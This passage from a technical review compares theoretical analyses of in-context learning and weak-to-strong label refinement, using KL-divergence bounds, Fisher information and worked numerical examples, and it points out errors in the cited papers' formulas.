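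They measure error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how much less log-probability the estimated distribution gives, on average, to answers drawn from the true distribution than the true distribution does. Their results use Fisher information, which measures how much one answer reveals about the parameters. If there are two possible answers with probabilities p and 1−p, and the parameter α is the log-odds between them, the Fisher information is p(1−p). It is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0099 when p is 0.99, because an answer that was almost certain reveals little. With several parameters, the Fisher information is a matrix, J.

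For exponential families, Corollary 1 says that with many demonstrations the expected error is close to r/n, where

r = ½ tr(J(q)·J̄⁻¹).

J(q) is the Fisher information at the query, J̄ is its average over the n demonstrations, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one parameter, an estimate that misses α by a small amount e gives a KL divergence of about ½J(q)e². The average of e² is about 1/(nJ̄), so the average KL divergence is about J(q)/(2nJ̄).

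Theorem 1 covers families that aren't exponential. It replaces J̄⁻¹ with a longer expression built from the slope and curvature of the demonstrations' log-probabilities, and the error still falls as 1/n. The linear probability model is one of these families, as long as its features capture the task fully and no answer's probability gets too close to zero.

### What carries over from the linear theory

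| Question | Linear theory | General theory |
|---|---|---|
| More demonstrations | bound proportional to 1/n for any n that determines the concept | error close to r/n for large n |
| More features or parameters | bound proportional to K | r = K/2 when J̄ = J(q) |
| Demonstrations that resemble the query | give the lowest similarity factor | give the lowest r among sets with a limited determinant |
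| Nearly certain answers | squared error close to zero | KL divergence still about K/(2n) when J̄ = J(q) |
| Too few demonstrations, or missing features | extra error terms | excluded by assumption |

The effects of n and K are almost the same without the linear model. The different error measures don't matter here, because the squared error summed over the answers is never larger than the KL divergence. So if the KL divergence falls as 1/n, the squared error falls at least that fast.

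The advice to choose similar demonstrations still holds, but in a weaker form. Under Corollary 2, r is at least K/2 if the determinant of J̄ is no larger than that of J(q), and it equals K/2 when the two matrices match. Suppose J(q) has diagonal entries 4 and 1 and zeros elsewhere. Matching demonstrations give r = 1, while a diagonal J̄ with entries 2 and 2, which has the same determinant, gives r = 1.25. But a diagonal J̄ with entries 4 and 4 gives r = 0.625, because demonstrations that reveal more about every parameter are better than ones that resemble the query. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the result needs the determinant constraint.

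A different constraint would also change which demonstrations are best. If the sum of the two entries can't exceed 5, the query's total, then entries of 3.33 and 1.67 give r = 0.9, which beats an exact match. In the linear theory, the scaling of the embeddings fixes this total, and an exact match minimises the similarity factor. However, that factor is part of an upper bound, so even there an exact match doesn't necessarily minimise the actual error.

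Tang and colleagues compute their similarity measure from the embeddings alone, so they can rank demonstrations before learning anything about the task. Fisher information depends on the answers' probabilities, which depend on the unknown α. If all the answers are equally likely, the Fisher information matrix is proportional to the linear theory's matrix, apart from the constant feature, which cancels. The embedding-based measure is then a reasonable first guess, but it becomes less reliable as the answers become more certain.

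The linear theory explains learning from few demonstrations by showing that the error nearly vanishes when the text almost determines the answer. This also holds in the exponential model if error is measured as squared error. With one parameter and demonstrations that match the query, the expected squared error for large n is about 2p(1−p)/n, where p is the probability of the likeliest answer. The linear model with one feature to learn gives the same result. This error falls by a factor of about 16 as p rises from 0.8 to 0.99, whereas r is ½ at both probabilities because it is based on a different measure of error.

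### The assumptions behind the general result

Both theories assume that the answers are independent of one another given the input texts. The later paper adds the assumption that the language model itself finds the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of α that makes the demonstrated answers most probable. Tang and colleagues instead specified a formula and applied it to the model's embeddings. The later paper is purely theoretical, so it offers no evidence that language models estimate anything by maximum likelihood.

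Maximum likelihood can give an infinite error when the prompt is short. Suppose the favoured of two answers has a probability of 0.8 and the prompt contains five demonstrations. There is a 33% chance that all five show the favoured answer. The maximum-likelihood estimate then gives that answer a probability of 1, and the KL divergence is infinite because the other answer can still occur. The linear estimator also gives 1, but its squared error is only 0.08. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the curvature of the log-likelihood is at least some minimum at every allowed value of α, which rules out extreme values.

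The same condition requires the demonstrations to carry information about every parameter, which a few multiple-choice demonstrations can't do when there are thousands of parameters. The linear theory has penalty terms for this case and for features that miss part of the task, but the general theory has no terms for either. In place of a linear model, which may not fit, the general theory assumes some other family that fits exactly.

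Theorem 2 gives a bound for exponential families that doesn't require n to be large. It adds terms proportional to 1/n^1.5 and 1/n² to r/n, but their coefficients grow roughly as K³ and K⁵. With 10 parameters, and with the constants that limit the information, the curvature and its rate of change all set to 1, the 1/n^1.5 term is larger than r/n until the prompt has about 22,000 demonstrations. The bound may be loose, and it doesn't explain why a handful of demonstrations can be enough.

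### The Gaussian example

The paper's one worked example has an error in its final formula. Each answer is a vector with mean α, and each entry of the input is the standard deviation of the noise on the matching entry of the answer. The Fisher information is then one over the squared input, so Corollary 1 gives

r = ½ Σ (harmonic mean of the demonstrations' squared inputs) / (query's squared input),

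with one term for each of the K entries. The printed formula has the arithmetic mean instead.

This reverses the advice about noisy demonstrations. For one entry, if the query and a single demonstration both have input 1, the expected error is 0.5. Adding a second demonstration with input 3, and therefore a noise variance of 9, changes the harmonic mean to 1.8 and lowers the error to 0.45. The printed formula would raise the error to 1.25, which would be correct for a plain average of the two answers, but maximum likelihood gives the noisier answer only a ninth of the other's weight.

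In the example, the mean answer is α and the estimate is a weighted average of the demonstrated answers. The estimate is therefore linear in the labels when the inputs are fixed, so the example also doesn't show what happens without linearity.

### Label refinement in a more general mixture

In the second pair of papers, the later result seems to reverse the earlier one completely. Somerstep and colleagues (2024) proved that refinement, in which a strong model rewrites a weak model's answers, can bring the error as close to zero as one likes. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) proves that refinement is inconsistent, meaning that its estimate doesn't converge to the target as the number of samples grows.

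The later paper drops linearity, but it changes other assumptions too.

| | 2024 paper | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Answer under one concept | linear in the question, plus Gaussian noise | any known parametric distribution |
| Probability of each concept | the same for every question | can depend on the question |
| Target | one concept | one concept or a mixture |
| Weak model's errors | bias or extra noise, with no overlap with wrong concepts | a separate set of parameters for each concept |
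| Demonstrations per refined answer | can grow | fixed at M |

The last row alone can explain the reversal. In the 2025 analysis, the strong model's refined answers follow a mixture of concepts, weighted by how often the model infers each one from M demonstrations. If the target is a single concept, every other concept keeps some weight unless the demonstrations would be impossible under it. Increasing the number of refined answers only reproduces this mixture more precisely.

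The linear model behaves the same way when the number of demonstrations is fixed. In the earlier case with two concepts, the query (3, 1) has the answer 3 under the right concept and 1 under the wrong one, and each demonstration adds 1 to the log-odds of the right one. After five demonstrations, the wrong concept has a weight of 0.0067, so the refined answers average 2.987, even over a million of them. The proof in the 2024 paper explicitly includes this bias, which disappears only as the number of demonstrations grows.

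The 2024 paper's appendix on hidden Markov models gives the opposite comparison, a nonlinear model in which refinement converges as the number of demonstrations grows.

| | Fixed number of demonstrations | Growing number of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Linear mixture | some error remains | error vanishes |
| Hidden Markov model | some error remains | refined answer converges to the right one |

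For a target with one concept, the reversal comes from holding the number of demonstrations fixed. The term "inconsistent" also doesn't indicate how large the error is. In the two-concept case, ten demonstrations would reduce the wrong concept's weight to 0.00005, which is too small to notice in practice.

A mixed target can cause an error that persists in long prompts. Suppose the target is to talk like a pirate 70% of the time and plainly otherwise, the two styles start out equally likely, and each demonstration adds 1 to the log-odds of the style it shows. If the strong model assumes that all the demonstrations in a prompt share one style, five random demonstrations lead it to choose the pirate style 77% of the time on average. With 100 demonstrations, it would almost always choose the pirate style. The error comes from assuming one style per prompt, and a mixture of linear regressions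 would fail in the same way.

### Fine-tuning on the weak answers

Both papers conclude that fine-tuning directly on the weak answers fails, but this conclusion depends on the linear model more than it seems to. Fine-tuning produces a blend of the original strong model and the weak one, so their errors can cancel if they point in opposite directions. For example, if the right answer is 10, the strong model's original average is 12 and the weak model's is 8, an equal blend gives 10. The linear model rules out this cancellation by assuming that the two errors are at right angles.

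The general model drops that assumption, so the errors can cancel. The lower bound in the 2025 paper remains positive in this example, but only because the paper expands a square incorrectly. It uses η, the weight on the strong model's original answers, where it should use η², and it halves the cross term. The conclusion is probably right for most real cases, because errors would hardly ever cancel on every question, but it isn't a theorem without some condition on how the errors relate.

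### A procedure that does converge

Somerstep and colleagues also describe a procedure whose error vanishes in the general model. It separately divides the strong model's answers and the weak answers into concepts, then pairs each weak concept with the most similar strong one. The final estimate combines the strong model's answers for each concept with the concept proportions found in the weak data. The concepts in a mixture of regressions can be identified if the coefficient vectors are linearly independent, which is a much weaker condition than orthogonality.

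The guaranteed convergence is very slow. For a mixture of regressions, the error bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the eighth root of the sample size, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the bound takes 256 times as much data. The paper describes the procedure as idealised and notes that it may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

They tried a simple version on the pirate task with GPT-4o-mini as the strong model. They grouped the strong model's answers into clusters, found the cluster closest to the weak answers, and fine-tuned on it. The resulting model learned the persona without losing accuracy, whereas refinement preserved accuracy but transferred the persona only partly. The experiment assumes that the strong model already produces some answers in the desired persona, which favours the new procedure because clustering only has to find them.

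The theory predicts partial transfer if the strong model remains unsure which style the demonstrations call for. A variant in the 2024 paper supports this explanation. Somerstep and colleagues asked the strong model to describe the weak answers' style in a sentence and then follow that description, and the style scores improved.

On GSM8K, the set of school word problems, training GPT-3.5-Turbo on refined answers worked less well than training it on answers from GPT-4o. This comparison is less informative because the ideal answers in the theory come from the strong model itself, once it has inferred the right concept. GPT-4o is more capable, so its answers may be better for reasons unrelated to inferring a concept.

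### Linearity, smoothness and enough data

The 1/n rate requires smoothness rather than linearity. KL divergence is lowest when the estimate equals the true α, so its slope there is zero and a small error in α increases it roughly in proportion to the square of the error. Liu and colleagues show this with a Taylor expansion in the parameters, where the distance from the estimate to the truth shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. Zhang and colleagues also use a Taylor expansion to estimate outputs, but theirs depends on the distance between two prompts, which doesn't have to shrink. The success of the parameter expansion is therefore no evidence that the prompt expansion is accurate.

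Refinement's error vanishes only with enough demonstrations and weak answers that indicate the right concept. Assuming linearity adds an explicit exponential rate for the decrease in error, which the hidden Markov analysis does not give.

Linearity matters most for guarantees about short prompts. When the features capture the task and the demonstrations determine the concept, Tang and colleagues' estimate of the concept vector is correct on average for any n. This is because the probabilities are linear in the concept vector and the estimator is linear in the features of the demonstrated answers. A maximum-likelihood estimate in an exponential family generally lacks this property, so the general theory needs large n or many correction terms.

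Predictions about the effect of replacing a particular demonstration also need linearity, and neither of the general theories can make such predictions instead. An average error that falls as 1/n is compatible both with demonstrations whose effects add up and with demonstrations that interact. Least squares has this rate when the labels are noisy and the inputs are varied, but its demonstrations can interact. If it fits a line through the origin to the noise-free demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4), either one determines the line and makes the other redundant.
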